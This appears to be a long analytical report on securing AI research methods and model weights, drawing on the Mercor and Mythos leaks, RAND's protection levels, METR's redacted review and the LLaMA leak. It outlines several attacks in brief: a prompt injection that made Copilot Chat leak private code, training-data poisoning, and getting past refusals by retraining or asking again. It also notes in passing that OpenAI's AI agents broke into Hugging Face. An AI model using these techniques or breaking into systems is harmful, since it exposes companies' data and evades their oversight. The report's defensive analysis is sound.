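A thief with that code could ask a model to explain each part and adapt it to another company's computers. But the thief would have to train a model to find out whether a training method gives better results, and a small group could not afford to do that at the scale of a leading model. A rival AI company could, and it would have the specialists needed for the work. Cheap AI analysis would save those specialists weeks of reading but would not replace them.

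### Fragments that fitted together

Some of an AI company's secrets are in other companies' files. Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, recruits people to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others. In March 2026 attackers stole the login details of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free software component, and used them to publish two malicious versions. These were available for about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, but that was long enough to compromise Mercor. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code (SANS, 2026). Mercor confirmed the breach but not the amount taken.

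Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI began investigating whether the thieves had its training data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) explains the concern that the files might reveal how the leading companies train their models. A customer tells its supplier what tasks it wants and what counts as a good answer, and those instructions show which abilities it is trying to improve. One such document reveals little, but a thief with thousands from several competitors can use a model to compare them and list what each company asks for that the others do not. No public evidence shows that anyone has done this.

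The breach more directly affected the contractors whose work Mercor sold. The stolen material included biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers, and Mercor faces at least seven class actions, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

One small part of the Mercor data proved useful. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos only to selected organisations, because the model was good at hacking. A handful of people in a private online forum began using it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate access to some of the company's systems. The group knew from the Mercor data which formats Anthropic had used to name earlier models (Tom's Hardware),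 and used them to guess the new model's online address.

Knowing the naming format makes a model's address easier to guess. If an address can have any of 20 beginnings and 50 endings around the model's name, there are 1,000 possibilities. Trying them all would leave hundreds of failed requests that a security team may notice, but someone who knows the format may need only one or two attempts. The contractor's login was just as necessary, because the right address would have been useless without permission to connect.

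Of the four assumptions, this one failed most clearly, and people seem to have combined the information themselves. Gizmodo reports that the group used bots to search GitHub for traces of unreleased models, but a simple program can do that. A language model would make the next combination easier to find, because nobody would have to remember that a question raised by one theft can be answered with a file from another.

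The known consequences were mild. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, which Tom's Hardware describes as a way to avoid attention. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic found no sign of any effect on its core systems. Anthropic could also cut off the group's access because the model ran on computers the group didn't control, which would not be possible with stolen weights.

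David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online group had got access to Anthropic's Mythos model, China already had too. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes no evidence for that claim. Lindner argued more convincingly that a leak was close to inevitable, because about 40 companies had permission to use the model and so thousands of people probably could.

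### How long old messages stay useful

Plans go out of date quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos 12 days after Fortune described the draft blog post, so competitors gained little advance notice. Much of the technical discussion in OpenAI's 2023 forum has probably lost its value too, because the company has since replaced its models several times.

Leaked information about a company's habits stays useful for longer. The Mercor files described how Anthropic had named its earlier models, and that was still enough to locate a new one. Claude Code had also leaked before. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that an early version exposed its original code in February 2025. Anyone who remembered that mistake could have written a short program to check every later release for the same one.

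Facts about people can even gain value with age, as with the younger applicants in the OPM files. A junior researcher who complained about a manager in 2023 may now run a team at a rival company. Passwords should expire, but the ransomware group Akira kept using old SonicWall login details long after SonicWall released its fix. An abandoned idea may become worth trying again once computing is cheaper. None of the AI company leaks is a proper test of this, because nobody has publicly shown what a model finds in a stolen message archive that is several years old.

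Deleting old messages would reduce the risk, but companies now have more reason to keep them. Anthropic advertises that its models can turn the billions of messages and files in Slack into "accessible and actionable knowledge". In June 2026 it introduced Claude Tag, an assistant that works inside Slack channels. Administrators can limit what it can access in each channel. Cat Wu, who heads product for Claude Code, gave her assistant access to her Gmail as well, so it could tell her when someone important wrote. An intruder who took over an assistant with that much access could ask it about the same messages and emails.

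## RAND's plan for protecting AI research methods

If a model can read years of staff messages for a few dollars, an AI company can no longer rely on the volume of its files to hide its research. It has to keep thieves out or limit what each theft yields. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), sets out what this would take. It adapts RAND's earlier scheme for protecting model weights so that it covers the knowledge of how to build models.

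### What counts as an insight

RAND defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some apply when a company first trains a model, such as a better way to clean the training text. Others improve a model after its initial training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide further training. The rest make a finished model faster or cheaper to run. RAND's definition excludes weights, raw datasets and widely known methods.

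A company can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but a single research insight may be in code, a design document, a chat, a slide and the heads of a dozen researchers. It may also be very short. Experts told RAND that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a party conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

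A thief can run stolen weights immediately, but needs computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen research insight. The insight can then improve every model the thief builds. For example, someone who had learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have made all their later models more useful. A thief who can't train models could still sell the insight to someone who can.

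### What a year of stolen insights is worth

From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months. That is a reduction of about 2.8 times per year, which RAND rounds to threefold. A developer exactly one year behind who stole every missing insight could therefore get the same result with about 35 per cent of the computing it would otherwise need. On a training run that would have cost $1 billion, that would save about $650 million.

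That is too high for most thefts, because the estimate covers the whole field's progress, including published research. Suppose the developer would have made half of the year's progress (three quarters of a halving) from published work and its own research. The run would then have cost about $595 million without the theft, so the stolen insights save about $240 million. The saving shrinks further as other companies discover the same insights.

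The calculation also leaves out the cost of finding the insights. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but this excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A rival with DeepSeek's methods could have skipped many of the earlier experiments, though it would still have needed its own hardware.

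### Twenty experts and 44 ways to steal an idea

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with ten experts. Ten more contributed separately, and the researchers also interviewed eight experts individually. Participants judged which attacks each of five classes of attacker could carry out and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find where the proposed defences were too weak or stronger than necessary.

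The resulting levels are organised expert opinion, and nobody has tested them against real attackers. RAND lists eight participants under security engineering or security leadership and only one under AI research, so the group was better qualified to judge threats than to judge how much the defences would burden researchers. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartmentalisation instead.

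Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack routes, of which 38 come from RAND's work on weights. Five of the six new ones exploit the fact that a person can see, hear or remember an idea:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing an employee out in a seemingly innocent conversation

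The remaining new route is to poison a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

RAND cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers captured sensitive information by looking at screens and desks in 91 per cent of attempts, about half of them in under 15 minutes. The experts considered spying through people the most serious threat. A thief who learns an idea in conversation has no files to analyse, so cheap AI analysis makes little difference to these routes. It matters more when someone steals a code repository or a chat archive.

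### Five levels of protection

Each of RAND's levels should stop one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table shows the upper limit of each class's resources and some of the measures each level adds.

| Level | Attacker | Added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions on staff computers; internal test models kept off the public internet |
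| 2 | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted disks; research shared only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Codenamed compartments; no personal devices or USB drives; software that flags unusual staff behaviour |
| 4 | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, with state support | Networks cut off from the internet; two people required to open the most sensitive files; searches of staff as they leave |
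| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with state support | No remote work; security clearances; top-secret work limited to one compartment per person; possibly housing on site |

Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, and many AI companies may already meet them. Level 3 starts to restrict daily work, but defence contractors already accept similar rules.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that levels 4 and 5 would probably change how a company operates. At level 4, staff would have to disclose relationships that could expose them to coercion and submit some papers and social media posts for review. They could work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They would also have to take holidays, so that colleagues covering for them might notice any misuse. At level 5, the rules would still apply when systems were down. Secure buildings and staff vetting can take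 years to arrange and may need government help. Even with these measures, RAND says only that level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Most of the experts from intelligence agencies thought soundproofed and shielded rooms were essential against a hostile state, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. The two groups differed on whether a particular company's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption, which RAND leaves companies to decide. Neither group generally denied the threat or the cost.

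### How compartments shrink a theft

RAND explains compartmentalisation with the example of Dr Chen, a researcher at an invented company. Her team chooses training data, and she wants to know how that choice affects another team's secret training recipe, which needs much less computing power than competitors' methods.

With no compartments, she asks a colleague on Slack. The colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. A thief who breaks into any of their accounts gets the recipe. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs its messages, but any logged-in employee can still open the recipe.

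At level 2, Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the recipe team. The head sends a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data. The summary gives Chen what she needs, and a thief who breaks into her account finds only the summary. This protection depends on managers being careful.

Software enforces the boundary at level 3. The recipe team's compartment has the codename Alpine and Chen's is Summit. Someone in Alpine writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel. Because this is the first transfer between the two compartments, the monitoring system raises an alert.

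At level 4, two people in Alpine must approve the transfer. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so even an intruder who controls every Summit server cannot read Alpine's files. The summary carries a hidden mark that would identify Chen's copy if it leaked, and her computer tracks any document she derives from it.

At level 5, Chen does not know who works in Alpine. An administrator forwards her question, two Alpine researchers write the answer, and a security officer checks it. The answer is then carried on a storage device to a fixed handover point, and two people must be present. A spy who recruited Chen would need a separate operation to get the recipe.

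Compartments help protect against cheap analysis because a model can extract only what a stolen collection contains. They also limit the connections a model can make between documents. Suppose a company has 10,000 research documents, which form about 50 million possible pairs. If it divides them equally among ten compartments, a thief who gets into one has 1,000 documents, which form about 500,000 pairs, only a hundredth of the original number.

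The real reduction would be smaller, since a sensible company keeps related documents together and the most useful connections are probably within a compartment. Compartments also cannot protect a short recipe from a thief who gets into the one that holds it. Some people have to combine work from several teams, which makes them the best targets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this need to combine work a particular difficulty for AI research.

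### What RAND says about AI

The RAND report barely discusses thieves using AI to read what they steal. None of the 44 routes involves using a model to search or connect stolen files. The workshop took place in the same month that Carlini and colleagues published their Enron tests, but the report came out a year later.

RAND's plan treats AI mainly as another way for secrets to leak. If a coding assistant can read all of a company's code, it may suggest a secret method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025 researchers found that an attacker could use hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak code and passwords from private repositories. RAND therefore recommends being careful about training models on sensitive insights at level 2, and banning coding assistants that send data to outside suppliers at level 4. A large AI company could run its own assistant instead,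 but it would have to give each compartment a separate one or limit what a shared one can read.

Cheap analysis also lets attackers do more with the people, time and money that RAND uses to classify them. RAND's weakest attacker has a budget of $1,000. That attacker would still have to steal the AI company's chat archive in the earlier example, but a cheap model could then read it for $30. A company that chose level 2 because it expected only small-time thieves may have underestimated what they could do with the files.

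### Deleting old messages

A company can also reduce what a thief finds by keeping less data. RAND recommends wiping discarded devices and, at level 4, setting temporary copies of sensitive data to expire, but it sets no limit on how long staff messages are kept.

A discussion on LessWrong, a forum that many AI researchers use, covered the arguments for such a limit. In April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, an administrator warned users in a post titled *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* not to put highly sensitive information in drafts or private messages. The administrator did not plan to delete old messages.

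The staff argued that an intruder would most likely run an automated search for passwords, cryptocurrency keys and access keys to AI services, all of which users can replace. Publishing everyone's messages would be legally risky for the thief and earn little. The administrator thought well under half of breaches lead to widely circulated data, and that large collections often disappear because nobody wants to pay to host them. A staff member called the messages "not that juicy" and put the chance that someone would publish them below 5 per cent.

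Deletion, in contrast, would certainly do harm. Someone returning after two years would find their conversations gone, and so would the people they had talked to. The administrator also estimated that reliable deletion from the site and its backups would take many months to engineer.

A commenter, Gwern, replied that a leak cannot be undone, and that more people would soon be able to hack such sites because freely available models are at most a year behind the best ones. Some users go on to important jobs, and hostile readers can misrepresent even innocent messages. Gwern proposed emailing users a copy of their messages, deleting everything from before 2026 within a month, and after that deleting messages after a year of inactivity. People who valued their history could keep it in their email accounts, which large providers protect better than a small forum can. A possible compromise from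 the discussion was to adopt the plan quickly if private messages started to leak from other sites.

If the chance of publication is 5 per cent, deletion is worthwhile when a leak would do more than 20 times as much harm as losing the archive. But that calculation leaves out thieves who have a model read the messages and never publish them. The administrator acknowledged this danger in general terms, writing that language models could make it profitable to exploit data that had been too voluminous to be worth the expense. Hosting costs also do little to protect text, since the 7.5 million messages in the earlier example would fit in 1.2 gigabytes. The compromise would work only if another site suffered first and people heard about it. Gwern's plan is therefore safer for conversations that nobody is likely to need, especially since users would get a copy.

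An AI company has more to lose from deletion. If it keeps one year of messages instead of three, a thief finds a third as many, but the company also loses its informal record of failed experiments. If its researchers forget two failures that cost $500,000 each and repeat them, it loses $1 million. The company could have a model collect the lessons before deleting the messages, but this would produce a short guide to its research. That is exactly what a thief wants, so the guide would need a well-guarded compartment. Deletion also doesn't remove copies on laptops or copies an intruder has already taken.

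### What secrecy costs research

RAND does not estimate how much its measures would slow research. The amount matters, as a hypothetical case shows. Without strict security, a company makes its training 2.8 times as efficient in a year, and a rival matches it by stealing everything. With strict security, the company would work at 80 per cent of that pace and achieve a 2.3-fold gain. The rival, no longer able to steal the company's work, would progress at half the original pace and achieve a 1.7-fold gain.

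The guarded company ends the year about a fifth less efficient than it would have been without the security, but more than a third ahead of its rival. If security had halved its pace, it would have had no lead. A company or government that cares mainly about staying ahead might accept the slower pace, while someone who wants useful AI as soon as possible might prefer the leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should keep secret, and note that experts dispute whether spreading them widely would benefit society.

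### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a company is developing AI safely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

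METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If algorithms were also improving at twice their earlier rate, the computing needed for a fixed result would halve every four months, and a year's insights would cut it to an eighth. That would give Anthropic more reason to guard its methods, and the public more reason to want to know how fast it was progressing.

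According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable ground for withholding a training method. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot check whether METR chose the right one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regretted redactions about one of the most serious findings, which was that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

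Some of the information Anthropic had withheld earlier was not a research method. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version also put the central estimate just below two, but added that it was plausible the company had exceeded two. A competitor could not use that sentence to build a better model, though it might learn how much to expect from using AI in its own research. Omitting the sentence changed the meaning of the public report, because readers were not told that the speed-up could plausibly be above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

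Readers know about these gaps because METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Anthropic had also shown METR (2026) an unredacted report on sabotage risks for a review that March. Letting a few trusted outsiders see everything preserves some scrutiny without giving competitors the details. But an evaluator has to look across compartments to judge a whole company, so its notes may combine information the company has kept separate. The evaluator might also be easier to steal from, so it needs security as good as the company's.

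### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees who deal with evaluators may also find it unclear what they can share. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

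The researchers rejected this account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

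Chan reports no details of what the three had shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether it endangered any secrets. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three wrote in a letter that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". If so, OpenAI may hear less about problems with its models, whoever is right about the firings. However, the letter is the only evidence of this, and the three have an interest in the dispute.

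RAND's higher levels would make such conflicts more likely. At level 4, a security team would monitor communications and unusual meetings for signs of an insider threat, and a researcher who often wrote to an outside evaluator might look much like one leaking to a rival. From level 2 upwards, RAND recommends protecting whistleblowers, but it describes this as a way to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders. A researcher who wanted to warn an evaluator about a dangerous model would need a separate rule on what they could share and with whom.

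## The LLaMA leak and the theft of stronger models' weights

Someone who steals a finished model's weights can skip the work of building a model, which a rival who steals only research methods must still do. The best-known case of a major developer losing control of its weights is that of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.

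### How the weights spread

Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta could ask websites to remove links but could not take back the weights.

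In June the two leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, because the protections seemed minimal, and asked how many researchers it had approved. The number matters because a single dishonest or careless recipient can leak the weights. If each recipient has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 39 per cent with 100 recipients and over 99 per cent with 1,000.

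### What people built with LLaMA

The original LLaMA could continue a piece of text, but Meta had not trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. *Google We Have No Moat*, an internal Google memo published by SemiAnalysis, reports that within about a month outsiders had versions that followed instructions and others that handled images. They had also made LLaMA smaller through quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely. The 13-billion-parameter version takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but only 6.5 gigabytes at half a byte, small enough to fit in an ordinary laptop's memory.

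The programmer Simon Willison reproduced a chart from the memo in which GPT-4 graded several models' answers, with ChatGPT's set at 100 per cent. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version scored 68 per cent. Alpaca, a version that Stanford researchers had trained further, came two weeks later and scored 76 per cent. Another version, Vicuna, came a week after that and scored 92 per cent. Google's chatbot, Bard, scored 93 per cent.

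These scores probably overstate how good the new models are, because a model that grades answers may give high marks to a confident answer even when it is wrong. Universities could get LLaMA with Meta's permission, so some of this progress would have happened without the leak.

### The harm people feared and the harm they saw

The senators feared that criminals would use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. They pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. But they could name only two problems that had already occurred. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had taken down its public version of Alpaca after it gave false and troubling answers.

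Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had predicted that the harm would be limited. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in March 2023, they noted that slightly weaker models had been free for years. They knew of no documented case of anyone using one maliciously, apart from a research study. They thought the cost of writing lies was not what held back propaganda. Citing Herley's argument about Nigerian scammers, they also said that spammers' main difficulty was finding the few people who would fall for a scam. They proposed that if reports of malicious use remained absent over the next few months, people should reconsider how large the risk was.

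Some harm did appear, mostly of a kind that didn't depend on deceiving anyone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 578* records an allegation that people used LLaMA to build sexually explicit chatbots, including one that role-played rape and abuse. Fortune later reported on a site whose most popular scenarios depicted child sexual abuse in text. The site's founder said that the open release of Llama had set off "a gold-rush-type of scenario".

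That remark concerns Meta's own releases more than the leak. In July 2023 Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, which makes later harm hard to blame on whoever leaked the first. Researchers linked to China's military built ChatBIT, a model for military use, from Llama 2, according to RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025).

The lack of a wave of fraud after the leak is only weak evidence that the leak was harmless. Nothing in a scam email shows that it was written with a private copy of LLaMA, just as nothing in a fraudulent loan shows that the borrower's details came from MOVEit. LLaMA was also weaker than the models anyone could already use online, so a thief who stole a leading model today would gain much more.

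### A private analyst for other stolen files

Cheap analysis makes leaked or stolen weights more dangerous only indirectly, because nobody has to read weights to use them. Most obviously, the thief gets a model that can read other stolen files in private.

If the group behind the espionage campaign of September 2025 had run a stolen copy of Claude on its own computers, Anthropic would have seen nothing and had no account to ban.

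*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers lose these controls because monitoring, filtering and banning all depend on running the model for the user. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often easily train it to stop refusing. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

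This also means a thief seldom needs stolen weights to read stolen data in private. Dubniczky and colleagues searched 100,000 papers with Qwen, which anyone can download. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even the companies' own controls only slightly hindered the intruder in Ethiopia.

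A stolen model would therefore help with reading stolen data only when the free ones are not good enough. In the Enron test, cheap models easily found passwords, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably found the affair. An extortionist with a customer database gains almost nothing from a stronger model. An intelligence service that wants to know which of 10,000 officials is hiding something might gain a lot, until a free model can do the same.

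### What a thief can learn from the weights themselves

A model's weights are stored as large tables of numbers. An engineer can work out from the tables' sizes and arrangement how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how many tokens it recognises. The tables also show whether the model is a "mixture of experts", which has many separate parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, keeps an online gallery of such designs for open-weight models. It lists Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, as having 1.1 trillion parameters, with 55 billion active at a time.

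The tables do not show how the developer chose the training data, which experiments failed or why it picked one design over others. Someone who wanted to build the next model would still need the algorithmic insights that RAND's newer plan is meant to protect.

A model's weights also contain some of its training text. In 2025 researchers at Stanford, Cornell and West Virginia University gave open-weight models short passages from books and calculated how likely each model was to continue them word for word. For passages covering 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens exactly. This kind of test takes less computation with the weights, because researchers can calculate the probability directly instead of asking the model for the passage thousands of times.

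Famous books appear in training data many times, while a private email may appear only once, so the result does not mean that a thief could recover most of a model's training data. The risk is probably higher for small specialised models trained on the same records many times, which may include some of those FulcrumSec took from Novo Nordisk. The thief also needs some idea of what to look for, but can use a model to write thousands of likely openings, such as the first line of a medical report, and pick out the continuations that look real.

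Another use is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger one. Paying customers usually see only the text the stronger model produces. Someone with the weights can also see the probability the model gave every alternative word, which gives the new model more to learn from, and no company can cut off their access. A commenter on LessWrong argued in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation much harder for Chinese developers. If so, those developers now have more reason to steal weights.

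### Stolen code and notes that make the weights useful

Meta had published the software for running LLaMA, so people with the leaked weights didn't have to write their own. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the software that runs their closed models, and it may depend on chips or internal systems that a thief doesn't have. A thief who also stole the company's code could have an AI agent explain it and rewrite it for other hardware.

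There is no well-documented case of a thief doing this with a leading model, so the evidence comes from similar work. After the Claude Code leak of 2026, Jin had a basic rewrite in another programming language working within hours. The espionage group that stole a drone's software development kit used AI to recover the design in several days. Getting a huge model to run efficiently across many processors is harder than either job, but both jobs used to take a team much longer.

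Stolen research notes would help a thief improve the model. The people who extended LLaMA had to discover by trial and error how to train it further. A thief with the developer's notes could look up which settings worked and which ruined the model. Asking ChatGPT to explain OpenAI's stolen notes would be risky, since OpenAI might recognise them, but the thief could ask the stolen model to explain them instead.

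### The hardware for a trillion parameters

Hobbyists could run LLaMA because it was small. The weights of a stolen model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill 1,000 gigabytes. A common type of AI processor has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the thief would need eight of them. That would leave 128 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

The number depends on how precisely the thief stores each parameter. The largest free models are also bigger than this. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Song (2026) on the Korean news site Wikitree. The table shows the fewest 141-gigabyte processors that can hold each model, not counting memory for the text.

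| Model | Two bytes per parameter | One byte | Half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| 2.8 trillion parameters | 40 | 20 | 10 |

A mixture of experts saves computing but not much memory, because the next token may need any of the experts.

A criminal gang could afford to rent eight processors. If each rents for $3 an hour, they cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. If they can process 10,000 tokens a second, they would get through the 300 million tokens of staff messages in the earlier example in a little over eight hours, for $200. Using GPT-6 Astra on the same archive would cost $3,000 or more. But a thief with only one archive to read would have to steal a model to save about $2,800.

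A state or a rival company with 8,000 processors could instead run 1,000 copies of the model, each handling many tasks at once, to find software flaws or do AI research.

The size of the weights also helps the defender. Sending a terabyte over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the systems that hold the weights to ten gigabytes a day, the theft takes 100 days, or 50 if the thief first shrinks the weights to half a byte per parameter. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic for this reason. The same limit would do little to protect the message archive, which is 1.2 gigabytes and could be copied out in under three hours.

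### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A thief's advantage lasts until someone releases an equally good model for free. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this delay by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

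If free models trail by three months and the thief needs one month to get the stolen model running, the lead is two months:

lead = time until release + open-weight gap − set-up time

If a model is already public, the time until release is zero. Anyone can pay to use it, so during those two months the thief gains privacy and freedom from refusals but no ability that other people lack.

Stealing an unreleased model gives the thief a longer lead. If the theft happens four months before release, a free equivalent is seven months away, which leaves a lead of six months after set-up. For the first three months of that lead, even paying customers have nothing as good. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the published scores earlier with private models, so the best free model is probably more than three months behind the best model in existence.

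Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when they found the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026. Someone who had stolen one of those models could have looked for the same weaknesses and kept any they found secret.

The lead is also longer in hacking, where the research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind. The estimate is based on scores from Epoch's cybersecurity index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In October, the best open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3, which scored 160. That put it between GPT-5.4, released in March (157), and GPT-5.5, released in April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

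AISI found a gap of four to seven months in the summer of 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer of these simulations.

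The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide to what a thief would gain, because developers can tune a model to a public test, or its questions may end up in the training data.

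The table applies the formula to each estimate, with one month for setting up.

| Estimate of the gap | Gap in months | Lead with a public model | Lead with a model four months from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| AISI, hacking | 4–7 | 3–6 | 7–10 |
| Mantell and Stewart, hacking | 6–7 | 5–6 | 9–10 |
| Earlier comparison, private tests | 8–10 | 7–9 | 11–13 |

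If stolen code and an AI agent cut the set-up time from a month to a week, each lead grows by about three weeks. That is a large gain for someone with a public model and a two-month lead, but a small one for someone with a year's lead.

Mythos, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, provides a check on these figures. By mid-October, no open-weight model had matched its score of 165 on Epoch's index. A thief who stole the weights in April and took a month to set them up would have had a stronger model than any open-weight one for at least five months.

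### RAND's levels and where companies stand

RAND's 2024 report is still the usual benchmark for protecting weights. Its five security levels are based on the same classes of attacker as RAND's later plan for research methods. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the team identified 38 routes of attack and estimated how feasible each was for each class of attacker.

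Attackers could get the weights through stolen passwords, software flaws, bribed employees, tampered hardware or physical break-ins. RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, giving fewer people access, and limiting what the software that runs the model can send out. This is practical because staff need to use a model far more often than they need to copy it.

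RAND made its estimates before AI agents could do much hacking. Small teams with agents can now try routes that once needed more people, as the 2026 break-ins at Anthropic and OpenAI showed. A defence that met level 2 in 2024 may therefore not stop the same class of attacker today. But the agents that broke into Anthropic did not reach the weights, which suggests that the company had kept the weights separate from its everyday systems.

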